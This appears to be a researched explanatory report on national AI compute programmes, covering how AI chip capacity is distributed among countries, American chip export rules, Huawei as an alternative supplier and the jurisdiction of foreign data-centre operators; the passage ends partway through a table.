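# National AI compute programmes and the international distribution of AI capacity

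## What national AI compute is and which countries have it

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. A national compute programme is a government's effort to bring this power onto its territory or under its control through subsidies, ownership, licences or diplomacy. India, France, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all have one. Governments and the companies that sell to them often call the result "sovereign compute" or "sovereign AI". These terms can refer to a publicly owned supercomputer, a private data centre campus with foreign investment, or a contract in which an American cloud company promises to keep a customer's data inside the country. Nearly all of these programmes depend on chips that American firms design, and many also depend on foreign companies to run the data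 centres.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplications and additions, and can do many thousands of these operations at a time. Nvidia, a Californian company, sells the most common kind, the graphics processing unit or GPU. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend series. The research group Epoch AI reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. The sales data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* list the Nvidia H100, released in 2022, at about $25,000 and 700 watts.

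AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's maximum rated speed for 8-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers eight binary digits long. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under American export limits so it could keep selling chips in China, counts as only 0.15.

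The unit is rough, as Epoch acknowledges, because a chip's useful speed depends on the job. For running trained models, memory and the links between chips often matter more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has more memory than the original H100 and does this work considerably better than its rating of 0.15 suggests. The choice of measure can also greatly change estimates of growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

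A cluster is a set of AI chips connected by links fast enough for them to work together on one task. Whether a country needs a large cluster depends on what it wants to do. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the very large collection of numbers that make it up, until it predicts its data well. To train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, a developer splits the work across many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results after every small adjustment, so most of them need to be close together and connected by very fast links.

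Inference, the running of a finished model for its users, is much more forgiving. One request occupies a few chips for a few seconds, and the next request can go to another building or another city. Ten thousand chips in ten towns could serve a lot of hospitals and ministries, and would be a poor tool for training a frontier model. A government that only wants inference can also skip training altogether and download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters for others to run on their own chips. (The line between the two is less clean than it used to be. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, and generating those attempts is itself inference, which tolerates more distance between machines.)

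### How compute became a national asset

Governments worried about data before they worried about chips. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) borrows the political scientist Stephen Krasner's notion of "interdependence sovereignty", the ability of public authorities to regulate what crosses their borders, and places the control of data flows within and between territories among the earliest ideas of digital sovereignty. On that view, a state could be satisfied with a law that kept its citizens' records on domestic servers, and it did not much matter who had made the servers.

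This changed for two reasons. The AI boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the chips scarce, and from October 2022 the United States required an export licence, a government's permission to ship controlled goods to a particular buyer or country, for advanced AI chips bound for China. Other governments could see that a foreign government was able to decide who got the chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes heavy government spending to guard against overdependence on foreign AI providers, and calls the concept of AI sovereignty behind it ambiguous. Policy thinkers in Washington tend to have a different worry. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that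 democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. The French or Indian government could accept that premise and still ask which democracy would control access to the infrastructure.

Nvidia did much to spread the term "sovereign AI". Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying, "Every country needs sovereign AI." The article describes installations of Nvidia hardware in Denmark, Thailand and New Zealand, which the company calls "AI factories", and cloud companies that offer sovereignty as a service. Nvidia has a clear commercial motive, because its biggest customers are a handful of American cloud companies, some of which now design their own chips, and every government that decides it needs a national cluster is a new buyer.

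Worries about depending on foreign companies for AI compute may be valid even when sellers benefit from them, but the sellers' interest affects which remedies they offer. A country that buys Nvidia chips to depend less on American companies has at best exchanged one kind of dependence for another. Stanford HAI's survey of national AI compute products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI similarly finds that they increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often change the form of the customer's dependence.

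### Three levels of control

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) splits sovereignty over AI compute into three things that can be checked: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms whose chips those data centres use.

Each level gives someone a different kind of power. The state where a data centre is located can tax, inspect and regulate it, and send in the police if necessary. The owner chooses the customers, and its home government may have legal means to make it turn one away. The chip designer controls the supply of replacement chips and of the software needed to use them, and is subject to its own country's export rules.

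A data centre in Frankfurt that Amazon owns and fills with Nvidia chips is German by location but American by ownership and chip supplier. If the French company OVHcloud owned it, it would be European by ownership but still American by chip supplier. Huawei's sites in China, which use Huawei's own chips, are Chinese in all three respects.

In national programmes, the middle level is often split between an owner and an operator, the company that runs a data centre or sells cloud services from it. For example, a sovereign wealth fund may own a campus while an American firm controls access to its computers, and for most practical purposes that control matters more than ownership.

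To compare countries on these levels, Hawkins and colleagues examined nine leading public cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market. They counted cloud regions, which are groups of linked large data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and that these 132 were in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had infrastructure for training, and the other nine had chips suited mainly to inference. (*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, cites Oxford researchers but gives 32 countries instead of 33.) About one state in six therefore hosted any AI compute from these providers. European cloud companies had a noticeable role in Europe and very little elsewhere.

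A count of regions does not show how much compute each one has, since a region with a few hundred GPUs counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The count also covers only public clouds, so it leaves out private sites that companies build for their own models and state-owned supercomputers, which are a large part of what national programmes pay for. The 33 countries are best read as the places where a customer could rent AI chips from a public cloud.

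The same three researchers drew an earlier version of this map in 2024, from a census of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). It divided the world into a "Compute North", whose countries host chips suited to developing advanced models, a "Compute South", whose chips are suited to running models developed by others, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI compute. The names caught on, and they still describe a real difference in what countries can do. The list of countries in each group has become dated, partly because countries have built more capacity since then and partly because the border between North and South depended on chip models. A GPU that was good enough for frontier training in 2024 is now mostly an inference chip.

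### Where the chips have gone

The best source for chip quantities is Epoch AI, which published national shares in October 2026 based on customs records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so, which includes the compute for all the programmes of Europe, India, Japan, Korea and the Gulf.

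The American share may still be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on the study, puts it at 78% for compute acquired in the first half of 2026. That figure warrants some caution, because Epoch's summary gives only the cumulative share and the press report wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington. The report also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. This is consistent with China having 10% of the compute, since chips like the H20 each count for much less than one H100.

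An older estimate added up the performance of known clusters in each country. Epoch AI reported that it gave the United States about three-quarters of the total and China 15% for May 2025. The two sets of figures can't be read as a trend, because the older set covers only clusters that researchers had identified, while the newer one covers traded goods and domestic output. They do give similar results for other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, as marginal in AI.

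Customs records can be used to estimate each country's AI compute because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Almost every buyer is outside Taiwan, so the chips then cross at least one border, and customs offices record the type of goods, their value, and their origin or destination. Tracing these records from Taiwan through the countries where factories build the chips into servers gives an estimate of how much value ended up in each country. Converting that value into compute requires assumptions about which chips were selling at what price. China's domestically made chips don't cross a border, so Epoch adds data on domestic production.

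Trade records can undercount chips because chips mostly travel inside other goods, and customs officers record a server as a server. According to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, the United States must be a net importer of around 15% of the world's chip production, yet it reported chip imports of only $40 billion, about 3% of the world total. Tariff codes also do not single out AI equipment. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to identify which ten-digit codes in American trade data belong to AI infrastructure. By that classification, AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025.

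Re-exports add to the confusion because one chip can be counted several times. The UN's trade data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, as AEI points out, so a chip shipped through Hong Kong to Shenzhen counts as an export twice. Waugh found that Mexico is a key US trading partner for both imports and exports of AI products, which is consistent with components going to Mexico and returning as finished servers.

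Smuggling sometimes shows up as a discrepancy in trade records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch's broader estimate is that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. If the 10% share excluded all of them, China's true share would be nearer 15%, a large correction for China that would barely change the American lead.

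Customs records don't capture remote use of chips. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the statistics correctly place them in Malaysia. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its smuggling estimate and noted in April 2026 that American rules generally permitted them. But in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule requiring companies to get permission before supplying AI compute to firms from China and other restricted countries, according to DIGITIMES's *美國封鎖中國遠端AI算力 BIS新規將星馬5國列為高轉運風險* (2026).

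None of these gaps could reverse a ranking of 72% against 10%, but they could determine where a small trading country ranks. Three billion dollars' worth of servers in transit, for example, might make up a large part of what Malaysia appears to own while barely affecting the American total.

### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These are the largest of the cloud and internet companies known as hyperscalers. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but does not include every owner.

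This 71% is close to the 72% that went to the United States only by coincidence. Some of the five companies' chips are in Ireland, Japan or India, and many of the chips in the United States belong to other firms. As Epoch AI notes in its account of the data, a company with headquarters in one country may build its data centres in another. This matters for national programmes because an unknown but surely large part of the rest of the world's 18% is American-owned.

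Ownership also does not determine who uses the chips. Most developers of frontier models rent the chips they train on from hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that location does not determine use either, since many of the machines in its dataset are open to customers anywhere through the cloud. An American-owned cluster in Norway could be used entirely by a company in London.

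The third level is chip design. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the remainder. Outside China, almost every national programme uses foreign-designed chips, even if it does well on the other two levels.

### How large a serious cluster is

The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. In its ranking of large sites that month, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to an estimate Ben Cottier published for Epoch AI in November. It probably uses more than 7% as much electricity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt.

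Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, based on Epoch's data, that only a little over 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026. They held about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. China had three of the top 60. Most deployed AI compute is therefore in smaller facilities, so countries that will never build a site like Colossus may still be able to host useful capacity, at least for inference.

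National purchases of AI chips look small beside the world total. By January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and would draw over 10 gigawatts before counting servers and cooling. A public cluster of 10,000 H100s would be a major purchase for a science ministry, but it is less than 0.1% of that total. To own 1%, a country would have needed 150,000 H100s, which would cost nearly $4 billion at list price for the chips alone, though newer chips give more computing for the money.

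The total also keeps growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Time to power, the time from approval of a data centre project to its first running chips, therefore matters a great deal. If a project takes two years, the world's annual sales of new compute will have grown about sixfold by the day it opens, and a cluster that seemed a respectable size when it was planned will be a minor one.

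### Three questions for every country

Three more practical questions help assess what a government gains from having clusters at home, which national shares and ownership tables alone do not show. The answers can conflict for a single country.

**Could a country's clusters keep running if a foreign supplier stopped cooperating?** That depends on the second and third levels of control, and on how long the dispute lasts. An export ban does not switch off chips that are already installed. A foreign operator can shut down access within hours by locking the accounts, while a cut in spare parts and software updates takes effect over months or years.

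A cluster of American chips seldom gives a country leverage over the United States or China, because the United States has so many more of them. Countries that could withhold something either one needs usually control chipmaking machines and materials, capital, or sites with spare electricity.

To train a competitive model of its own, a country needs a large amount of compute in one place, under one developer's direction for months, and engineers who know how to use it. A country with plenty of chips in total may still be unable to do this if the chips belong to many operators who rent them out by the hour. The requirement also rises every year, because "competitive" means close to the latest models from the best American and Chinese developers.

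A small public supercomputer run by local staff might pass the first test but could not pass the third. A gigawatt campus under American management could be large enough to train frontier models, but the US government could still order it to shut down.

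## American chip export rules and the Chinese alternative

The US government can stop the sale of an Nvidia chip to a buyer in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi even if the chip never enters the United States. These chips are usually made in Taiwan, and may then go to a server assembler elsewhere in Asia before reaching the buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants and refuses export licences.

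### Why American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

The United States controls foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a product made abroad if it comes directly from American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, etches and inspects its wafers with American machines, and its customers design their chips with American software. The rule therefore covers essentially every AI chip that leaves TSMC, and TSMC obeys it because it could not run its factories without those machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its chip controls in November 2026 but kept the rule's worldwide scope, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison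 Foerster.

The rule applies to manufacturers as well as sellers. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a case in which BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies. After that, any factory making chips for these companies needed an American licence to deliver them.

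Because a blacklisted company can order through a front company, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging firms to run extra checks on their customers. They must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise. The November 2026 rule reduced those grounds for chip designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. A Malaysian or Brazilian start-up that designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC is still subject to American licensing.

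### How a licence decision works

The seller, either the chip designer or the company that builds the chips into servers, normally applies for the export licence. A government that wants a cluster has no formal role in the application and makes its case through diplomats. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the speed of the chip, the destination, the home country of the buyer's parent company and the intended use.

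BIS measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP), its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold is 4,800, just under the score of the older A100. An H100 scores about 15,800. The H20 scores only about 2,400, so BIS imposed a separate licence requirement on it for China in April 2025.

The export rules take a buyer's parent company into account because Chinese firms can build data centres outside China. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the data centre is in a country such as Norway. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, BIS confirmed this requirement in guidance of 31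 May 2026 because the collapse of a later rule had left companies unsure whether it still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies then review the application under a published policy, which can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its customers so that no barred party uses the chips remotely, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for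 H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the applicant must also show that the exports will not exceed 50% of the computing power shipped to customers in the United States.

Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the January change left the presumption of denial in place for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so an American exporter could find it easier to license an H200 for Shanghai than for a Shanghai company's data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

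Export licences can come with conditions unrelated to the chips. The United Arab Emirates, for example, got its licences alongside a pledge to invest in American data centres on a matching scale.

### The Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to replace these country-by-country dealings with a single worldwide formula. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes its licence requirement for advanced chips, which applied to every destination, with exceptions. The rule also placed the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Its stated aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect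 AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries and companies that accepted security conditions have large clusters.

The exceptions sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, faced almost no limits. China, Russia and the other embargoed states could expect a refusal. All other countries, including India, the Gulf states, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier, each capped at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or a third of one per cent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026.

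Companies that met American security standards could exceed the cap. A company with a national authorisation could build up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a middle-tier country by the end of 2027. A hyperscaler with a universal authorisation could put up to 7% of its AI compute in any one such country, as long as it kept at least 75% in the United States and the eighteen allies. These limits were generous to American operators. The five largest hyperscalers owned a total of roughly 10 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so an average one could have placed about 150,000 in India, three times India's basic national cap. The rule would therefore have limited Indian-owned compute much more tightly than compute located in India.

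Industry and several partner governments protested, and in May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which it produced eighteen months later. The rule's text stayed in the regulations in the meantime, causing confusion that BIS had to clear up in its May 2026 guidance.

An executive order created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, during that gap. The programme promotes exports instead of rationing them. Groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular foreign markets, and the government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One stated purpose is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Selected packages still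 have to comply with export controls, including any licence requirements. A country that buys a package gets American chips, an American operator and American models in a single purchase, which combines the levels of control that the previous section separated.

### The rules in force since November 2026

The current regime dates from 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. (The text writes "Super Intelligence" wherever one expects "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order requires the term.)

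The United States again requires licences for chip exports to a list of destinations rather than worldwide. The list keeps the countries that were on it before 2025, including China, Russia, the Gulf monarchies and much of Central Asia, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there might end up in China. France, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and South Korea are not on the list, so buyers there can import Nvidia's best chips without a licence unless they have a Chinese parent company or plan to serve Chinese customers on a large scale. But the Commerce Secretary can add any country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

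For the five new countries, BIS waives the licence requirement for chips going to companies with an American parent, provided the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. As under the Diffusion Rule, the easiest way for these countries to get AI compute is to let American firms own it.

The larger change is that renting out computing power can now require a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that in 2009 and again in 2014 BIS took the view that selling computing time over a network was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy. The licence requirement applies when a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about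 760 H100s) to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

This control applies to data centres everywhere, including those in countries that need no licence to import chips, and it still applies after the chips are sold. If a French operator bought its chips for French customers and later wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, the operator has to apply to Washington for a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier deals contestable. BIS says in *BIS Issues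 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

Smuggling explains much of the tightening. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. It counted nearly 300,000 in indictments and press investigations alone, though many of these allegations remain unproven. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Another case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found about 86,000. Many of Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, whose trade records with China show a large gap in server shipments.

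BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American control system. Malaysia reacted within days. Its trade minister said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with US AI chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The article puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. A week later, Malaysia advised operators not to host or serve seven companies on the American blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

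### What a cut-off does at once, and what it does over time

Refusing an export licence blocks only the next shipment of chips. A cluster with local staff, local power and an open-weight model on its own disks would still work normally on the first day of a dispute.

The losses come later, beginning with hardware. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs had interrupted training on 16,384 H100s 148 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, which is too pessimistic an assumption, the cluster would have lost about 6% of its chips in a year at that rate. An operator without access to spares can take parts from some servers to repair others, and could keep running inference this way for years. Large training runs are affected sooner, because one failed chip can halt thousands.

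Morrison Foerster notes that the November controls cover associated software and technology as well as chips, so an operator refused a licence can also lose software updates and technical help. Installed drivers keep working, but without updates, security holes stay open, and new models may need software versions that the operator can't lawfully get.

The third loss is a falling share of the world's AI compute, which may be the worst loss for a country that wants to train its own models. If world compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a country that cannot add to its clusters will have about 15% of its original share after two years, even if none of its chips fail. Russia is the closest existing example. The state-controlled bank Sber had two Nvidia supercomputers before the American restrictions of 2022 and still released its own chatbot, GigaChat, in 2023, but Russian models have not been near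 the frontier since.

Switching chips off from a distance would be a power of another kind, and no American rule in force provides for it. Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. (An operator's power to lock accounts is separate, and would exist with any make of chip.)

American law does not yet require chips to report their location, although that could change soon. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have some way of checking whether each advanced chip has been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists the options as inspections, company attestations and location signals, or "pings". Pings usually work by having a server at a known place send the chip a message and time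 the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing from the company in writing.

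Even if Congress acts this month, the requirement would take effect slowly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to impose a basic mechanism, which could be just periodic audits. Stronger mechanisms would wait for an assessment due within two years and could then take two more. In July, lawmakers moved to attach this and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Supporters were still trying to get them into the final text.

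For a national programme, location reporting would matter mostly because the United States would know where the country's chips were and could make the next shipment depend on their location. The mechanism required in the first year would not stop a chip from working.

### Huawei as a second supplier

For governments that dislike the American terms, China is the only source of AI chips designed outside the American system in any quantity, and its supply is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips its share could be around 1% by 2028. AI chips need very fast memory, and American controls cut Huawei off from the newest products of the three leading makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

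Huawei can't satisfy demand even in China. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The same article reports that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mainly to run them. Foreign buyers would probably have to do the same. To compensate for its weaker chips, Huawei connects very many of them, up to 100,000 in a planned design.

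Huawei has so far announced more abroad than it has delivered. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported the company's interest in that region in June. Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, reported a plan to enter the South Korean market in the last quarter of the year. The firmest step came on 30 November, when Huawei's cloud division put its Ascend 950 cluster service on sale to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. Customers of this service depend on China for both the chips and the company that operates them.

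Malaysia's government has come closest to buying Chinese AI chips. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from September that the government was leaning towards Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million, but had not signed anything. A purchase would have made Malaysia the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones.

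In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C chip anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. The warning rests on the foreign direct product rule. If Huawei had the chip designed or made with American technology and without a licence, the United States considers it illegal to buy or run the chip. No government has yet publicly defied the warning.

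Huawei's offer of inferior chips can give a government bargaining power even if it never buys them. Suppose that, net of price, an Nvidia cluster is worth 100 to a government and a Huawei cluster is worth 30. If Nvidia is the only seller, the government will accept American conditions that reduce the Nvidia cluster's value by up to 100. If Huawei also makes a credible offer, the government will reject conditions that reduce it by more than 70. American officials who want to keep Huawei out of the market have a reason to keep their conditions below that limit. The loans and guarantees of the AI Exports Program suggest that they take the competition seriously.

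A government's threat to buy from Huawei has to be believable, and Huawei's small output does not rule this out, because a national project may need relatively few chips. At an H100's list price, Malaysia's whole project budget would buy about 20,000 chips, while DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a single site. If Beijing wanted showcases abroad, Huawei could supply a few governments at the expense of its customers in China. It could not supply twenty, so the threat gives the most bargaining power to governments that ask early.

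The buyer's potential losses matter more. Malaysia's national project is tiny compared with the nearly $100 billion invested in its data centres. Most of those data centres need American chips, which Washington can make harder to get. That risk lowers the value of the Huawei option to well below 30, perhaps below zero. A country with little American-equipped business to protect could threaten to choose Huawei more freely, though it would also have less that Washington wants to keep.

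## Foreign operators and foreign law in national data centres

American export rules mostly affect chips a country has not yet received. The operator of a data centre controls the chips already running there, and must also obey the government of its home country. An American judge may be able to order an American company that runs a cluster in France to hand over the data stored on it, even if the cluster serves French hospitals.

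### Territory and nationality

States claim authority over data centres on two main grounds. Under the territorial principle, a state governs what happens on its soil, so France can regulate a Microsoft data centre near Paris. Under the nationality principle, a state also governs its own citizens and companies when they act abroad, so the United States can give Microsoft orders about the same building. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls the operator a "jurisdictional hook", meaning a legal basis for a government to claim authority over something otherwise outside its reach.

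Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a legal claim gives a government control depends on its power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states involved. The US government has considerable power to enforce its orders against American companies because their headquarters, senior executives and most valuable assets are in the United States.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A foreign operator weakens both kinds of sovereignty for the host country because it is bound by another state's law and controls administrator access.

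### American and Chinese laws on companies abroad

The best-known American law of this kind is the CLOUD Act of 23 March 2018. It grew out of a dispute in which American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not apply there. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. American authorities can now demand data from any company under American jurisdiction, even data stored abroad, as the French AI news site ActuIA explains.

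Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, described the law's limits under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She said the authorities can get the content of a customer's files only with a judge's approval and probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a specific serious crime. American intelligence agencies can also use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which doesn't require a separate warrant for each foreign target. Google's representative told the inquiry that American rules prevent the company from publishing the exact number of these requests, so it publishes ranges, such as 0 to 500.

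The CLOUD Act covers only data and gives nobody the power to switch off a cluster. American sanctions can have nearly that effect for a particular customer, because they forbid American companies, including their subsidiaries and employees, to provide services to anyone on the sanctions list. A witness under sanctions told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that, in practice, American providers close all of a sanctioned person's accounts. The president can impose such sanctions by executive order, without a judge's approval. For a government worried about keeping its AI compute running, sanctions are therefore a greater danger than the CLOUD Act.

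Richardson and colleagues list China with the United States among the countries that compel their companies to comply with government requests for data wherever the data is stored. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In practice, a Chinese company has little prospect of successfully challenging an order, whereas an American company can go to an independent court and sometimes win, as Microsoft says it has done over a surveillance order.

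### How much American companies operate

Richardson and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure how many data centres these laws could affect. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 countries, all outside the United States. The projects include existing and planned sites and have a total value of $360 billion. For each country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question and then checked the sources by hand. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

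The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. They used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity because few projects disclose how many chips they have.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
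| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
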